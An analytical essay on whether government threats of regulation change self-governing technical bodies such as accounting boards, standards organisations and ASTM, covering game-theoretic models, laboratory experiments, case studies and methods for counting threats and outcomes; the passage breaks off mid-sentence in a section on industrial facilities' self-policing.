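# How often threatened regulation actually changes self-governing technical bodies

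## Self-governing technical bodies and the threats made against them

A self-governing technical body is a private or mixed organisation that writes and maintains technical rules which others follow. One decides how American companies report a loss on a bond, while others decide how a toy must behave in a flame test or how a web browser finds the computer that a web address refers to. Companies and regulators treat much of what these bodies write almost as if it were law, even though none of them is a parliament or a ministry. Governments mostly tolerate this and often encourage it. Occasionally, however, officials dislike a rule and tell the body to change it or lose its role in writing the rules.

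### Why governments leave the rules to others

Governments delegate rule-making to a trade mostly because officials know less than people in the trade do. Ogus (1997), in *Self-Regulation*, a survey of the economic literature, treats delegation as a way to save money. People in a trade already know its practices, so they spend less on working out sensible rules and checking whether anyone keeps them. Their procedures also tend to be looser than a ministry's, which makes rules quicker and cheaper to amend. The trade usually pays for the regulation too, whereas taxpayers would pay for a public agency. The political scientists Héritier and Lehmkuhl (2008), in *The Shadow of Hierarchy and New Modes of Governance*, add that a government may also delegate to put some rules out of its successors' reach.

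Private committees can also set standards across borders, where a statute generally doesn't apply. One committee can seat engineers from forty countries and publish one text for all of them. American policy reflects this advantage as well as the savings. *Federal Participation in the Development and Use of Voluntary Consensus Standards* (US Office of Management and Budget, 2016) directs federal agencies to use private consensus standards unless the law forbids it or the standard is impractical for the purpose. An agency that chooses its own standard over an available private one has to file a report explaining why. The policy doesn't bind Congress, which also threatens regulation.

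Members of a technical body also benefit from the arrangement, because they avoid a statute drafted by outsiders. Where buyers can't judge quality before they pay, decent suppliers share an interest in a common standard, since one bad supplier damages the reputation of the rest. Members can also write rules that keep competitors out and prices up. Ogus collects studies that found profits from such rules among lawyers, dentists and sellers of spectacles, with less conclusive results for architects and some medical professions. These are mostly licensing regimes, and a standards committee usually can't forbid anyone to trade, so the finding applies only partly to technical bodies. Lax rules are the more likely problem. *Designing Self- and Co-Regulation Initiatives* (McEntaggart, Etienne and Uddin, 2019), a review of about a hundred sources for the British government, found that rules on food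 and alcohol marketing tend to be weak when the industry defines them.

### The bodies, and what each depends on

Accounting boards decide how companies measure profits, debts and losses in their published accounts. The American board, the Financial Accounting Standards Board (FASB), gets its legal standing from the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American securities markets. In a policy statement reaffirming the board's status, the SEC (2003) recognised FASB standards as "generally accepted", the label that securities law requires. Companies that issue securities fund the board through an annual fee, which the SEC reviewed for 2025, so the board also depends indirectly on the SEC for its money. The SEC has said that it must oversee the board effectively and that the board's independence is important, but these aims conflict when a standard angers people. In CLS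 Blue Sky Blog's *SEC’s Chief Accountant Speaks on SEC and PCAOB Developments* (2025), the chief accountant still describes the oversight in mild terms, as support for a responsive process that serves investors.

The International Accounting Standards Board (IASB), in London, has no single patron of this kind. Its standards bind companies only where a jurisdiction adopts them, and the European Union must endorse them before they take effect there. Héritier and Lehmkuhl hypothesize that a private rule-maker has more freedom when it answers to several public authorities that want different things. If so, a threat from one adopting jurisdiction should influence the IASB less than an SEC threat influences the FASB, unless that jurisdiction is very large.

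The European standards organisations are CEN, CENELEC and ETSI. CENELEC covers electrical equipment, ETSI covers telecommunications, and CEN covers most other products. They write harmonised standards at the request of the European Commission, the EU's executive. Authorities presume that a product which meets a harmonised standard also meets the matching EU law, but only after the Commission has published a reference to the standard in the EU's Official Journal. The Commission also contributes money. National standards bodies vote on the text at CEN and CENELEC.

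Internet bodies keep names and protocols consistent across networks that nobody owns as a whole. ICANN coordinates the domain name system and collects fees from the companies that run and sell domain names. Until 2016 it did part of this work under a US government contract. The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), a loose association of engineers, writes protocols, and the World Wide Web Consortium (W3C) writes standards for web pages. IETF protocols are voluntary and spread if software firms choose to use them. There is no official licence that a minister could revoke.

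Advertising code bodies write and apply rules on what advertisements may claim. In Britain, the Advertising Standards Authority applies codes written by an industry committee, and a levy on advertising spending funds the system. The Authority relies heavily on publishers and broadcasters agreeing to refuse offending advertisements. According to research reported by McEntaggart and colleagues, independent funding gave the British scheme a credibility that its Spanish equivalent lacked.

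To influence one of these bodies, an official has to find something it needs and threaten to take it away. Such a threat is easy to find for the FASB but hard to identify for the IETF, short of a law that tells software makers which protocols to use.

### What counts as a threat

Scholars call this pressure the shadow of hierarchy. Héritier and Lehmkuhl use "hierarchy" to mean the decisions of legislatures and executives. The shadow is the influence that a possible decision has on private rule-makers before it is made. It covers inducements as well as threats, since a government can offer to endorse a body's rules. Héritier and Eckert (2008), in *New Modes of Governance in the Shadow of Hierarchy*, studied voluntary environmental agreements in European industry and found that the threat of legislation made companies willing to regulate themselves. Once the companies had headed off the legislation,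 they were under much weaker pressure as they carried out their promises.

A body can face the general possibility of regulation for decades. A threat of regulation is a signal from officials that they will legislate, override or replace a body unless it changes what it does. Threats are more specific than the general possibility, so it may be possible to count them. The legal scholar Halfteck (2006) points out in *Legislative Threats* that such a signal also contains a promise that the legislator will drop the matter if the target complies.

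*Ruling by bullying* (Álvarez Ugarte, 2026), a study of pressure on internet platforms, uses a broader definition. It counts any statement or act by which officials with regulatory power convey that they want someone to change their conduct, even if they mention no consequence. A study or a guidance document can form part of the pattern. This definition is reasonable for studying how pressure feels inside a company, but it is too broad for counting threats. It would include almost any critical speech by a minister, which would make threats in general look less effective than they are. The narrower definition requires a consequence, stated or implied.

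Halfteck sorts threats into explicit, implicit and anticipatory ones. An explicit threat names the demand and the consequence. At 2017 hearings on election disinformation, for example, Senator Dianne Feinstein told internet platforms to "do something about it, or we will". In an implicit threat, the official states a wish without naming a consequence. During the 1970s Richard Wiley, who chaired the agency that licenses American broadcasters, urged them to adopt a "Family Hour" suitable for children. Wiley testified that he had merely been sharing some thoughts. Álvarez Ugarte recounts that the broadcasters quickly did what he wanted.

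Nobody states an anticipatory threat; the body acts because it expects trouble, perhaps after watching campaigners organise. In *Preempting Uncertain Regulatory Threats*, Lyon and Maxwell (2004) model an industry that does not know whether an advocacy group will set off a bill or whether the bill would pass. They find that more uncertainty can either increase or decrease self-regulation. Anticipatory threats are hard to count because they have no date and no statement to quote, and the body can always claim that it would have acted anyway.

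In two British cases described by McEntaggart and colleagues, the industry explicitly threatened with regulation did less to regulate itself than the one that wasn't. After complaints that pub companies were exploiting their tenants, the government asked the companies to regulate themselves, and later gave them a deadline. They missed it, made no progress when given another chance, and were placed under a statutory code in 2016. Egg producers faced public alarm about salmonella in the 1990s but no explicit threat of regulation. They set up a scheme with compulsory vaccination and independent audits that came to cover around 85% of British eggs. The comparison is limited because the industries also had different commercial incentives. Egg sales had fallen, so the producers had a financial reason to act, while the pub companies presumably stood to lose money by treating tenants better.

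### New rules, old rules and closed doors

A threat to make a new rule is harder to carry out than a threat to enforce an existing one. When Thierry Breton, then a European commissioner, wrote public letters to platforms about their duties under the EU's Digital Services Act, the law was already in force and the Commission could open a case whenever it chose. It did open one over TikTok Lite, a version of the app that paid users rewards, and TikTok withdrew the product from Europe some months later. An official who threatens a new rule still needs to draft a text and often to find a majority for it, and the effort may fail.

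Technical bodies mostly face threats of new rules, not of enforcement, because a board that writes an unpopular accounting standard has broken no law. Withdrawing recognition doesn't fit neatly into either category. The SEC, for instance, could stop recognising the FASB's standards without a new statute, but it would then need other standards to replace them.

Officials who could legislate sometimes threaten instead, partly because a threat takes less effort and draws out information that only the industry has. Wu's *Agency Threats* (2011) defends the practice for fast-moving industries, where a formal rule would rest on facts that are still changing, but finds it much harder to justify in settled ones. Halfteck is less comfortable with it. A legislator who threatens needs no majority and faces no veto, and no court reviews the result. Officials who couldn't get a bill passed are therefore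 among those with the most reason to threaten, so the recipient can't assume that legislation would follow.

Álvarez Ugarte classifies official pressure by how much of it outsiders can see, from private to public, and by its setting, from informal to formal. An angry email is private and informal, while a regular working group between an agency and an industry may be just as private but is formal. A minister's remark to a journalist is public and informal. A legislative hearing or a published bill is public and formal, and the target usually learns more from it, because an official who has spent time on drafting has shown some commitment.

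Private threats are a serious problem for evidence. Álvarez Ugarte reviewed 92 events from 2021 that an American court described in *Missouri v. Biden*, a case about government pressure on social media companies. Nearly three quarters of them (67) were emails, calls and meetings, and only 23 were public announcements. These figures shouldn't be treated as a general rate, because they come from one year of one dispute, and critics have attacked the court's account of the facts. Technical bodies are probably easier to observe than platforms. Many of them publish drafts and invite comments before they change a standard, so outsiders can follow the change even if the threat was private, though they can't see why the body proposed it.

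### Four ways a threat can end

Suppose a private institute writes a country's standard for stepladders, and shops stock only ladders that pass its tests. After several accidents, the minister tells the institute to toughen the tipping test within a year, or the ministry will write its own.

The institute may toughen the test, so that manufacturers widen the feet and the ladders on sale become harder to tip over. It may instead make a change on paper, such as adding a clause that asks manufacturers to give due attention to stability, while the same ladders pass as before. It may also refuse to change anything. The threat may then lapse, for example because the minister loses her post and her successor has other priorities, or the ministry may carry it out by issuing its own test, which overrides the institute's.

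Newspapers would probably describe both the real change and the change that existed only on paper as the institute giving in. They might not report the refusal that led to nothing.

Actual disputes can pass through more than one of these outcomes. The pub companies revised their codes slowly and with little penalty for those who ignored them, then stalled for a while without consequence, and were finally overridden. Sometimes a target makes a concession and the law passes anyway. In 2022 ByteDance, which owns TikTok, moved the default storage of American users' data to servers of the American company Oracle to calm fears about its links to the Chinese government, but Congress still passed a law aimed at the company in April 2024. This could mean that the concession fell short of the demand, or that the implied promise to hold off on legislation in return for concessions was worth very little.

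Álvarez Ugarte cites research on threats against pension funds, oil companies, cereal makers and many others, and describes the practice as "usually effective". That may be right, but a long list of successes doesn't show how often threats succeed, and researchers have little reason to write about threats that nobody acted on. What share of officials' threats against self-governing technical bodies changed the body, and how did those threats differ from the rest?

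## Why a threat can work and what makes it credible

A government may regulate a threatened body whether or not the body concedes. The body therefore has to choose between accepting a certain loss to make regulation less likely and giving up nothing at first but running a greater risk of being regulated.

Take the stepladder institute again. Call the cost of changing its test C. This would include new equipment and the anger of manufacturers who have to redesign their ladders. L is what the institute would lose if the ministry issued its own test, mainly fees and influence. The institute also has to guess p0, the chance of regulation if it refuses, and p1, the chance of regulation if it concedes. Refusing has an expected cost of p0 × L. Conceding costs C for certain, plus p1 × L for the risk that remains. The institute should therefore concede when C + p1 × L is less than p0 × L, or, rearranged,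 when

C < (p0 − p1) × L

Suppose C is 2 million euros, L is 10 million, and p0 is 0.5, so that refusing costs 5 million on average. If a concession would cut the chance of regulation to 0.1, conceding costs 3 million on average and the institute changes its test. If the chance would only fall to 0.45, conceding costs 6.5 million and refusing is better. The ministry is equally likely to punish a refusal in both cases, but in the second the institute expects a concession to make little difference. With these figures, the institute concedes only if p1 is below 0.3.

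A threat therefore needs a believable promise not to regulate if the institute changes. A minister may gain nothing by sounding fiercer, because raising p0 and p1 by the same amount doesn't change the institute's decision.

Under the inequality, a concession is wasted if regulation comes anyway, which may be too pessimistic. A concession might persuade the ministry to write a milder test, or prepare manufacturers for a strict one. If the concession cut the loss from regulation from 10 million to 6 million, conceding at a p1 of 0.45 would cost 4.7 million, slightly less than refusing. Concession and regulation may also hurt different people. Manufacturers pay to redesign the ladders, while the institute's staff lose their jobs if the ministry takes over. A committee of manufacturers might therefore refuse a deal that the staff would accept.

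### Believing the threat and believing the promise

According to Halfteck, a threat can change behaviour only if the recipient believes that the legislator means it and that the bill has a high enough chance of becoming law. A backbencher may be sincere, but if her bill has a one-in-ten chance of passing, the institute should pay at most 1 million euros to make her stop. A minister with a safe majority could pass almost any bill, but the institute may suspect that she would rather spend the parliamentary time on something else.

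In *Legislative Threats*, Halfteck attributes a threat's credibility to the legislator's prior commitments, reputation and emotional motives. A legislator who has promised a bill by a certain date would be embarrassed to drop it. One who has carried out earlier threats would damage a useful reputation by backing down, and an angry one may go ahead even if the bill isn't worth the political effort. Halfteck illustrates the theory with a selection of ten cases that demonstrate the power of threats, so we can't tell from them how often legislators meet these conditions.

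Some of these sources of credibility make a promise to drop the threat after compliance less believable. Anger may outlast the concession, and a minister who has promised voters a ladder law may have to deliver one even if the institute does everything she asked. Reputation is more useful, because an official can earn one for dropping threats after compliance as well as for carrying them out. But one legislator can't promise on behalf of the others, so p1 may stay high even if the person making the threat is honest.

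*Threats Without Binding Commitment* (Shavell and Spier, 2002) studies the extreme case in which the threatener can't commit to anything. The victim has no reason to pay if carrying out the threat would hurt the threatener. If it would benefit the threatener, payment gives the threatener no reason to hold back, so in a game with a fixed number of periods the victim pays nothing and the threatener goes ahead. But when the game has no fixed end, the victim may make a stream of payments, and the threatener may wait because more money is coming. Standards bodies and ministries deal with each other for decades, so a series of small concessions is a plausible outcome for them too.

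Unlike a blackmail victim who pays in cash, a technical body can comply in a way that weakens the reason for the threat. If its new test stops ladders tipping over, the ministry has much less reason to write its own, and may drop the matter even if it never promised to. This works less well if the minister also wants credit for passing a law.

### Conceding just enough

*Self-Regulation and Social Welfare*, a 2000 article by the economists Maxwell, Lyon and Hackett, applied similar reasoning to pollution. Campaigners have to spend money on organising and lobbying to get a law passed. Companies can therefore prevent a law by voluntarily cutting pollution enough that campaigners would gain too little from it to justify the expense. The economists tested this on releases of toxic chemicals in American states, using membership of conservation groups to measure the threat. Companies reduced releases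 more where membership was higher. That fits the theory, but the evidence is indirect, because states with many conservationists may also have more customers who avoid polluters, and membership doesn't show whether any official actually threatened regulation.

Maxwell, Lyon and Hackett also found that pre-emption can leave society better off than a law. Suijs and Wielhouwer (2019), in *Disclosure policy choices under regulatory threat*, attribute this gain to avoided lobbying costs. They omit those costs from their own model of how much companies tell investors.

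Two firms compete for one investor's money. Each chooses in advance how accurate its public report will be, from 0.5 (no better than a coin toss) to 1 (always right). Managers may prefer vague reports, since clear bad news drives the investor away. A regulator can force both firms to report with full accuracy, but the investor ends up paying for enforcement. The threat is credible only if the investor's gain from regulation exceeds that cost.

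Suppose each firm returns 3 for every unit invested with probability 0.4 and nothing otherwise, while a safe investment returns 1. By Suijs and Wielhouwer's formulas, the investor earns 1.2 on average if the firms' reports are worthless and 2.28 if they are fully accurate, a gain of 1.08. If regulation would cost 1.1 per unit invested, it would cost more than this gain, so the firms can ignore the threat. If it would cost 0.5, the threat is credible, and one firm has to raise its accuracy to about 0.90 to prevent regulation. The investor then earns 1.78, the same as under full regulation after subtracting its cost. The required accuracy rises as regulation gets cheaper, reaching about 0.97 at a cost of 0.4.

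The investor in this example does no better under the threat of regulation than under regulation itself, and Suijs and Wielhouwer find the same for risky investments generally. With safer investments, one firm may disclose everything because an accurate report will probably be good news, and the investor then does better under the threat than under regulation.

If the same logic holds for technical bodies, the size of a concession depends on what rule or institution the government could use in place of the body's own. A ministry with no ladder engineers would have to hire some before it could write a test, so the institute can concede less. But companies can misjudge how much they need to concede. American firms disclosed more about their environmental liabilities in the early 1990s, when the SEC was threatening to regulate, but the disclosures were still insufficient and further regulation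 came in 1996.

### Leaving the concession to somebody else

Only one of the two firms in the example has to improve its reports. That firm attracts the investor's money about 42% of the time, and its rival, whose report stays vague, gets it the other 58%. Under regulation each firm would get the money only 32% of the time, because the investor would choose the safe option whenever both reports were bad. Each firm would therefore rather improve its own reports than face regulation, but it would prefer that the other firm do so, and the regulator acts if both wait.

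Suijs and Wielhouwer think this may explain some failures of self-regulation. They mention Dutch real estate funds, whose regulator wanted at least 75% of them to join a self-regulated disclosure scheme. Some funds were more willing than others, and after five years they still had no overall agreement. In 2007 Harvey Pitt, a former head of the SEC, warned a conference that hedge funds could either regulate themselves or leave it to the government. The funds didn't disclose enough to avert new laws in the United States and Europe, although a financial crisis in between would probably have brought some regulation anyway.

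A standards committee removes part of this problem, because one vote changes the rule for everybody. Members can still leave it to others to argue for an unpopular concession, or ignore the new rule. The firms in Suijs and Wielhouwer's model have only a nonbinding understanding, with no committee or enforcement, so the model fits companies that make parallel promises better than it fits an accounting board. If the model is right, an agreement with a few market leaders may be enough to satisfy officials, provided that the leaders will put up with rivals who do less.

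### A laboratory test

Van Koten and Ortmann (2014), in *Self-Regulatory Organizations under the Shadow of Governmental Oversight*, tested whether people will make concessions in advance to keep a government from intervening. Their game is based on a 2005 model by DeMarzo, Fishman and Hagerty. In that model, financial agents can cheat clients by hiding profits, and a self-regulatory body decides how often to investigate its members. Without government oversight, the body investigates rarely, and clients have to pay the agents high success fees to keep them honest. The government moves second and can add its own, more expensive investigations. The theory predicts that the body will investigate as often as the government would have done alone, so the government adds none.

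In the baseline version of the experiment, each side could choose no investigation, a low investigation rate (32%) or a high one (67%). The table gives the body's payoff first and the government's second.

| Government's choice | Body: none | Body: low | Body: high |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10, 1 | 17, 7 | 11, 13 |
| Low | 14, 4 | 10, 9 | 0, 10 |
| High | 8, 6 | 0, 7 | 0, 9 |

The body gets its highest payoff, 17, if it investigates at the low rate and the government does nothing. But a government that sees the body choose the low rate does best to investigate at a low rate too, which leaves the body with 10. If the body chooses the high rate, the government stays out and the body gets 11, so pre-emption is the body's best choice, though by only one point.

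In December 2011, 168 participants in Prague played ten rounds each, half of them as the body and half as the government. The instructions used neutral language, so participants weren't told that they were playing regulators. They played with random partners within 28 independent groups of six. Eight groups played the baseline, eight played a version with bigger differences between payoffs, eight had six options instead of three, and four saw the game drawn as a decision tree.

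At first, fewer than half of the pairs typically reached the predicted outcome. By the last few rounds, 50–60% did in all four versions, compared with the 11% Van Koten and Ortmann calculate for random play. Participants playing the government chose the best reply more than 90% of the time in the last two rounds. Those playing the body had to work out the government's reply before they moved and found this harder, with 50–90% of their choices right by the end.

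Van Koten and Ortmann conclude that the experiment bears out the theory. This seems a little generous, since many pairs still did not reach the predicted outcome after ten rounds. In the version with bigger payoff differences, limiting players to three options also changed the prediction. The body's best move became to investigate at the low rate and let the government add some investigations, so reaching the predicted outcome in that version is evidence of foresight but not of pre-emption.

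The result also depends on the body moving first and the government seeing what it did. If both sides in the table had to choose at the same time, the body would do nothing and the government would investigate at the high rate. They would then earn 8 and 6 instead of 11 and 13. Van Koten (2015), in a follow-up also titled *Self-Regulatory Organizations Under the Shadow of Governmental Oversight*, found that the theoretical result depends on an assumption about how the two sides interact. Governments also don't usually withdraw as completely as the theory predicts. Van Koten (2018) notes in *Self-regulation and Meta-regulation* that in practice they mostly add some oversight of their own.

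The threat in Prague was credible because the payoffs gave the government player a reason to step in whenever the body did too little. A real ministry may have no such reason.

### Whether officials should govern by threat

Even a threat that works may be a bad way to govern. Wu defends threats in fast-changing industries by comparing them with formal rules and with doing nothing. A formal rule is likely to last a long time, even if officials knew very little when they wrote it. Doing nothing lets companies settle on their business models without public input. A threat is faster than a rule, and Wu argues that an agency can usually retract a threat that proves unnecessary. Companies can also refuse to comply, in which case the agency has to take formal action.

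Brito, in *"Agency Threats" and the Rule of Law*, calls this a false dilemma, because an agency that lacks facts can hold an inquiry or a workshop. Officials who know too little to write a good rule can't make a good threat either, and a mistaken threat does harm if companies obey it. Brito doubts that officials would readily retract a mistaken threat, since they may want to protect their reputations. This is a serious problem for Wu, because the reputation that makes threats credible also gives officials a reason not to withdraw them.

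Wu and Brito disagree about a case from 2004, when the chairman of the US Federal Communications Commission said in a speech that internet users should be able to reach the applications of their choice. The Commission then investigated Madison River, a small telephone company that was allegedly blocking internet calls. In less than a month the company agreed to comply and paid $15,000, without admitting wrongdoing. Wu considers this a useful threat. Brito objects that the chairman had announced the policy without rulemaking, and that courts later found the Commission had no authority to issue such rules. A small company may still prefer to settle, since fighting an investigation can cost more than $15,000 even if it wins.

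Brito's other main example is magnetic balls sold as desk toys, which some children had swallowed. In July 2012 the US Consumer Product Safety Commission demanded that sellers stop selling them and recall those already sold. Eleven firms agreed and two refused. Commission staff then contacted the main retailers of one of the two, Maxfield & Oberton, and suggested that they remove the product. Several did, and the company closed that December, before anyone had ruled on whether the toy was unsafe. Brito relies heavily on the chief executive's account and admits that this is one anecdote, but it shows how officials can get around a refusal. The retailers could drop one toy at little cost, whereas the company depended on it. A ministry could similarly press shops to stop using the ladder institute's test, whatever the institute decided.

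Wu's argument is strongest for new technologies and business models, so it gives weaker support to threats against technical bodies in settled industries, such as stepladders and much of accounting. It applies better to internet standards, at least when they deal with a new practice.

Halfteck goes further than Brito on accountability, concluding that the long-run damage threats do to democratic government, social stability and investment always outweighs any short-run gain in efficiency. That claim is sweeping and would be very hard to test. Halfteck would replace the threat with a law aimed at an outcome or a risk, with a delayed start and a conditional expiry. A parliament might pass a ladder law that takes effect in two years unless accidents fall by half. The institute would then put p0 close to 1 and p1 close to 0, and should accept almost any effective change that costs less than the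 full 10 million euros. However, the minister would need a majority before she could make the threat.

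## How to count threats and measure change

To find out how often threats work, a researcher needs a list of threats that includes the forgotten ones. Listing the threats first and then finding out how each one ended is safer than starting with changed standards and looking for the pressure behind each one, because the second method finds only threats that came before a change.

### Deciding what goes on the list

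An episode counts if a named official or legislature threatened an identifiable body with a consequence for refusing, such as a new law or a rival standard. If nobody stated the consequence, something more specific than a general power to regulate must have pointed to it at the time, such as a pending bill on the same subject.

*Held Back* (Gosselar, 2008), a report for the American campaign group Public Citizen, describes a dispute over cribs. In March 1995 the US Consumer Product Safety Commission told ASTM International, a private organisation that writes product standards, that crib slats were endangering infants. That October it called ASTM's existing standard inadequate and asked for a better one. ASTM declined, and manufacturers blamed poor quality control, not design, for the incidents, which included 12 deaths between 1985 and 1996. In December 1996 the Commission published the notice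 that formally opens work on a mandatory rule. The threat dates from that notice, because until then the Commission had only asked for a better standard.

The list of threats should come from records that officials create whether or not a threat works, such as bills, hearing transcripts and notices of proposed rules. The researcher chooses a period and a type of record, then lists every threat that fits before reading what the body did next. Memoirs and official histories can fill gaps, but they tend to leave out threats that came to nothing.

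Even an official record can be lopsided. Gosselar's account of the cribs comes from a list of seven rules that the Commission had been working on since 2004 or earlier and still hadn't finished in February 2008. Such a list can't include a threat that the Commission carried out. Bunk beds, for example, are missing because the Commission already had its own rule, which dates from 2000 and goes further than ASTM's standard, according to CPSC's *U.S. Consumer Product Safety Commission Fiscal Year 2025 Agency Report*.

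### Dating the threat and the response

The date of the response should be the date of the body's formal decision, usually a vote, because announcing a review takes a body little effort. What the body was doing before the threat also matters, since a threat can at most speed up a change that was already on the agenda.

A researcher then needs a time limit after which an unchanged standard counts as a refusal. The limit has to leave room for due process, the consultation and voting steps that a body's own rules require before a standard changes. ASTM issued its revised crib standard in 1999, more than two years after the Commission's notice, so under a one-year limit it would have counted as a failure. But a fifteen-year limit would count unrelated changes as successes, because most standards change for some reason in that time. Five years seems a reasonable compromise for most bodies. Threats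 that haven't yet reached the limit are listed as pending and left out of the success rate.

### Coding the outcome

Each episode gets one of five outcomes. The right-hand column applies them to the stepladder institute.

| Outcome | Meaning | The ladder institute |
|---|---|---|
| No change | The body keeps its rules and procedures, and the official doesn't act | The test stays the same and the minister loses interest |
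| Change on paper | A new rule, code or promise leaves the conduct it covers as it was | A new clause recommends stability, and the same ladders pass |
| Changed rule | The body adopts a rule that alters what its followers do | The test gets harder and manufacturers widen the feet |
| Changed governance | The body alters who makes, funds or oversees its decisions | Consumer groups get a third of the votes |
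| Replaced or overridden | A government rule or a new institution takes over some or all of the body's work | The ministry issues its own test |

The outcomes are not ranked from worst to best. If the ministry issues its own test, the minister may get the ladders she wanted, but her threat has failed to make the institute change. Giving consumer groups a third of the votes might lead to better tests for decades, or it might be a way to put off changing the ladder test.

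A threat can lead a body to change its rule in the opposite direction from the one the official wanted. For example, the institute could respond to the minister by deleting its tipping test and telling her that stability is now her responsibility. A separate entry therefore records whether the change gave the official all, some or none of what they wanted.

If an episode has several outcomes, the last one within the time limit counts and the earlier ones go in a note. The British pub companies therefore go under "replaced or overridden", even though they revised their own codes first. If a body changes both its rules and its governance, only the change that addresses the official's demand counts.

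Change on paper is the hardest outcome to identify, because it requires evidence of conduct as well as the text of a rule. Cigarette lighters in the United States had a voluntary safety standard, but Gosselar quotes the Commission's finding that 40% or fewer of cheap and disposable lighters met it. Few standards have even this much evidence on compliance. *Consumer Product Safety Commission* (2012), an audit by the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), found that nobody routinely tracks compliance with voluntary standards. Industry representatives and consumer groups told the auditors that compliance was generally high, and some put it at 90% for certain standards.

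The code "changed rule" is provisional if nobody has measured conduct. After the crib standard was revised, for example, the Commission spent most of the next decade evaluating whether the new version worked.

### What would have happened anyway

A change that follows a threat may have another cause. An accident, for example, can lead a minister to threaten regulation and a committee to change its rules, and the committee might have acted without the threat. Some of the better evidence comes from cases in which a body refuses a request, then grants it after a threat is attached, with little else changing in between.

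ASTM did this over cribs and again over portable bed rails, in which infants had become trapped and suffocated or strangled. In May 1999 the Commission sent ASTM a proposed standard for the rails. ASTM didn't vote on it, and later declined to act on a modified version. In October 2000 the Commission opened work on a mandatory rule, and a year later it voted unanimously to take the next formal step. ASTM approved a voluntary standard in 2003, which led the Commission to stop work on its rule. Both cases count as rule changes in roughly the direction the Commission wanted, and ASTM's earlier refusals make it hard to believe that it would have acted as soon without the threat. Gosselar reads the Commission's 2007 annual report as a sign that it was dissatisfied with the bed rail standard, so the Commission may not have got everything it wanted in that case.

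American law makes the Commission's promise to drop a threat unusually believable, because the Commission must end its rulemaking if a voluntary standard is likely to be adequate and most of the industry is likely to follow it. This makes p1 in the earlier inequality (the chance of regulation after a concession) low. The threat to regulate after a refusal was less believable. The Commission is supposed to finish a rule within 14 months of its opening notice, except in unusual circumstances, but the seven unfinished rules had been waiting for nearly six years on average, so ASTM might have refused and still avoided regulation for a long time.

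Other comparisons can help when a body never refused an earlier request. A draft from before the threat may already contain the change, or a similar body in another country may have made the same change without any threat. A case with no comparison is best recorded as "unknown".

Politicians also don't pick their targets at random. Bischof, Daske and Sextroh (2020), in *Why Do Politicians Intervene in Accounting Regulation?*, studied how members of the US Congress intervened in disputes over accounting rules, including how companies should value financial assets and whether they should count stock options as a cost. Both special interests and the politicians' own ideology helped to explain who intervened. The study gives no success rate for politicians' threats, but its findings make success harder to interpret. If politicians intervene where companies are complaining, the accounting board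 has probably heard from the same companies, and it may retreat more because of their arguments or anger than because of Congress. This problem is less likely when ideology drives the intervention, though a politician with strong beliefs may also be harder to satisfy with a concession.

### Threats that leave no trace

Failed threats often go unrecorded. A minister who threatened the ladder institute and then forgot the threat has no reason to mention it again, and the institute may prefer not to remind her.

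Suppose officials make 100 threats, and 30 of them change the body in the way the officials wanted, so the true success rate is 30%. Journalists and historians write about 24 of the 30 successes, because a changed rule is news, but only 14 of the 70 failures. A researcher who collects everything they wrote will find 38 threats, 24 of them successful, and will report a success rate of 63%, even if all 38 accounts are accurate.

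More generally, let a be the share of successes that get written up and b the share of failures. The odds of success in the written record are then the true odds multiplied by a/b. In the example, a is 0.8 and b is 0.2, so the recorded odds are four times the true odds. Reading more accounts of the same kind doesn't help. With 1,000 threats instead of 100, the researcher would find 240 successes among 380 cases, which is still 63%. Anyone who knew a and b could correct the figure, but b depends on the number of threats that nobody wrote about.

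Halfteck's ten cases of legislative threats are an extreme version of this problem, because their purpose is to show what threats can do. If ten threats drawn at random had all worked, we could be fairly confident that most threats work, since even a true success rate of 74% would produce ten out of ten only about 5% of the time. Ten chosen successes don't support that conclusion, because a legislature whose threats worked one time in fifty would still produce ten successes for every 500 threats. The cases are useful for showing how a threat can work, and how Halfteck chose them matters little for that purpose.

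Leaving out private threats could bias the success rate in either direction. A body that gives in to a private threat can present the change as its own idea, so a count of public threats misses that success. But officials may also make many private threats that everyone ignores, and the count misses those failures too. Most of the pressure described in *Missouri v. Biden* was private, so private threats could easily outnumber public ones.

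When a body changes before anyone threatens it, there is no threat to record. In the baseline version of the Prague experiment, a self-regulatory body that played perfectly would never have prompted a government investigation, so a researcher who counted only investigations would have concluded that government oversight did nothing. Real threats are probably made more often against bodies that are stubborn or have misread the officials, since more accommodating bodies have already made the change. A count of threats therefore tends to understate the total influence of the shadow of hierarchy, even if it correctly measures how often explicit threats succeed.

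### Ten voluntary standards for every mandatory one

The Consumer Product Safety Commission's figures look like a large sample of threats. Gosselar reports that between 1990 and 2007 the Commission issued 38 mandatory rules and took part informally in creating 390 voluntary standards, about ten for every mandatory rule. Later official figures can't extend this tally because they count different things. GAO counted 174 new, revised or reaffirmed voluntary standards that the Commission monitored or supported in fiscal years 2007 to 2011. In fiscal 2025, Commission staff worked on voluntary standards for 92 products, product areas or hazards.

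The 390 voluntary standards and 38 rules don't show how often threats succeed, because there is no reason to think that a threat preceded most of the voluntary standards. Counting every voluntary standard as a successful threat, and every rule as a threat the Commission had to carry out, would give a misleading success rate of 91%. Since 1981 the law has directed the Commission to defer to a voluntary standard that deals adequately with a hazard and is likely to be widely followed. *The Consumer Product Safety Act*, a Congressional Research Service legal overview written for Congress, describes deference as the requirement in most instances. A voluntary standard is therefore the normal result even when there is no conflict.

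A mandatory rule also doesn't mean that a body refused to change. Lighter manufacturers themselves asked for one in 2001 because imported lighters weren't meeting the voluntary standard. In October 2024 the Commission published a rule for nursing pillows that is stricter than ASTM's standard. Congress had told it to go beyond voluntary standards for infant products wherever a stricter rule would further reduce the risk of injury, so the Commission would have had to do this even if ASTM had cooperated fully.

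The ratio also rose sharply just as the Commission almost stopped writing rules, which makes no sense if it measures how often threats succeed. From 2004 to 2007 the Commission took part in 141 voluntary standards and issued three mandatory rules, or 47 to one. Subtracting these from Gosselar's totals leaves 249 standards and 35 rules for 1990 to 2003, or about seven to one. By this measure, a commission that never wrote a rule would have a perfect score, even though nobody would have any reason to fear its threats.

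To calculate a real success rate, someone would have to take every notice in which the Commission opened work on a mandatory rule, remove those where no standards body had been asked to change anything, and find out how each remaining case ended. This would be laborious but possible, because the notices are public.

### Whether threatened firms keep their promises

Statistical studies of individual firms can reveal more about conduct, because there are thousands of firms and regulators keep records on them. In *Making Self-Regulation More Than Merely Symbolic*, Short and Toffel (2010) studied American industrial facilities subject to the Clean Air Act, the main federal law on air pollution, between 1993 and 2003. They asked when a facility's commitment to police itself leads to better compliance and when it is only symbolic. They identified commitments through a federal policy that reduces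 penalties for companies that find, report and correct their own violations, then examined whether the facilities' compliance practices and results improved.

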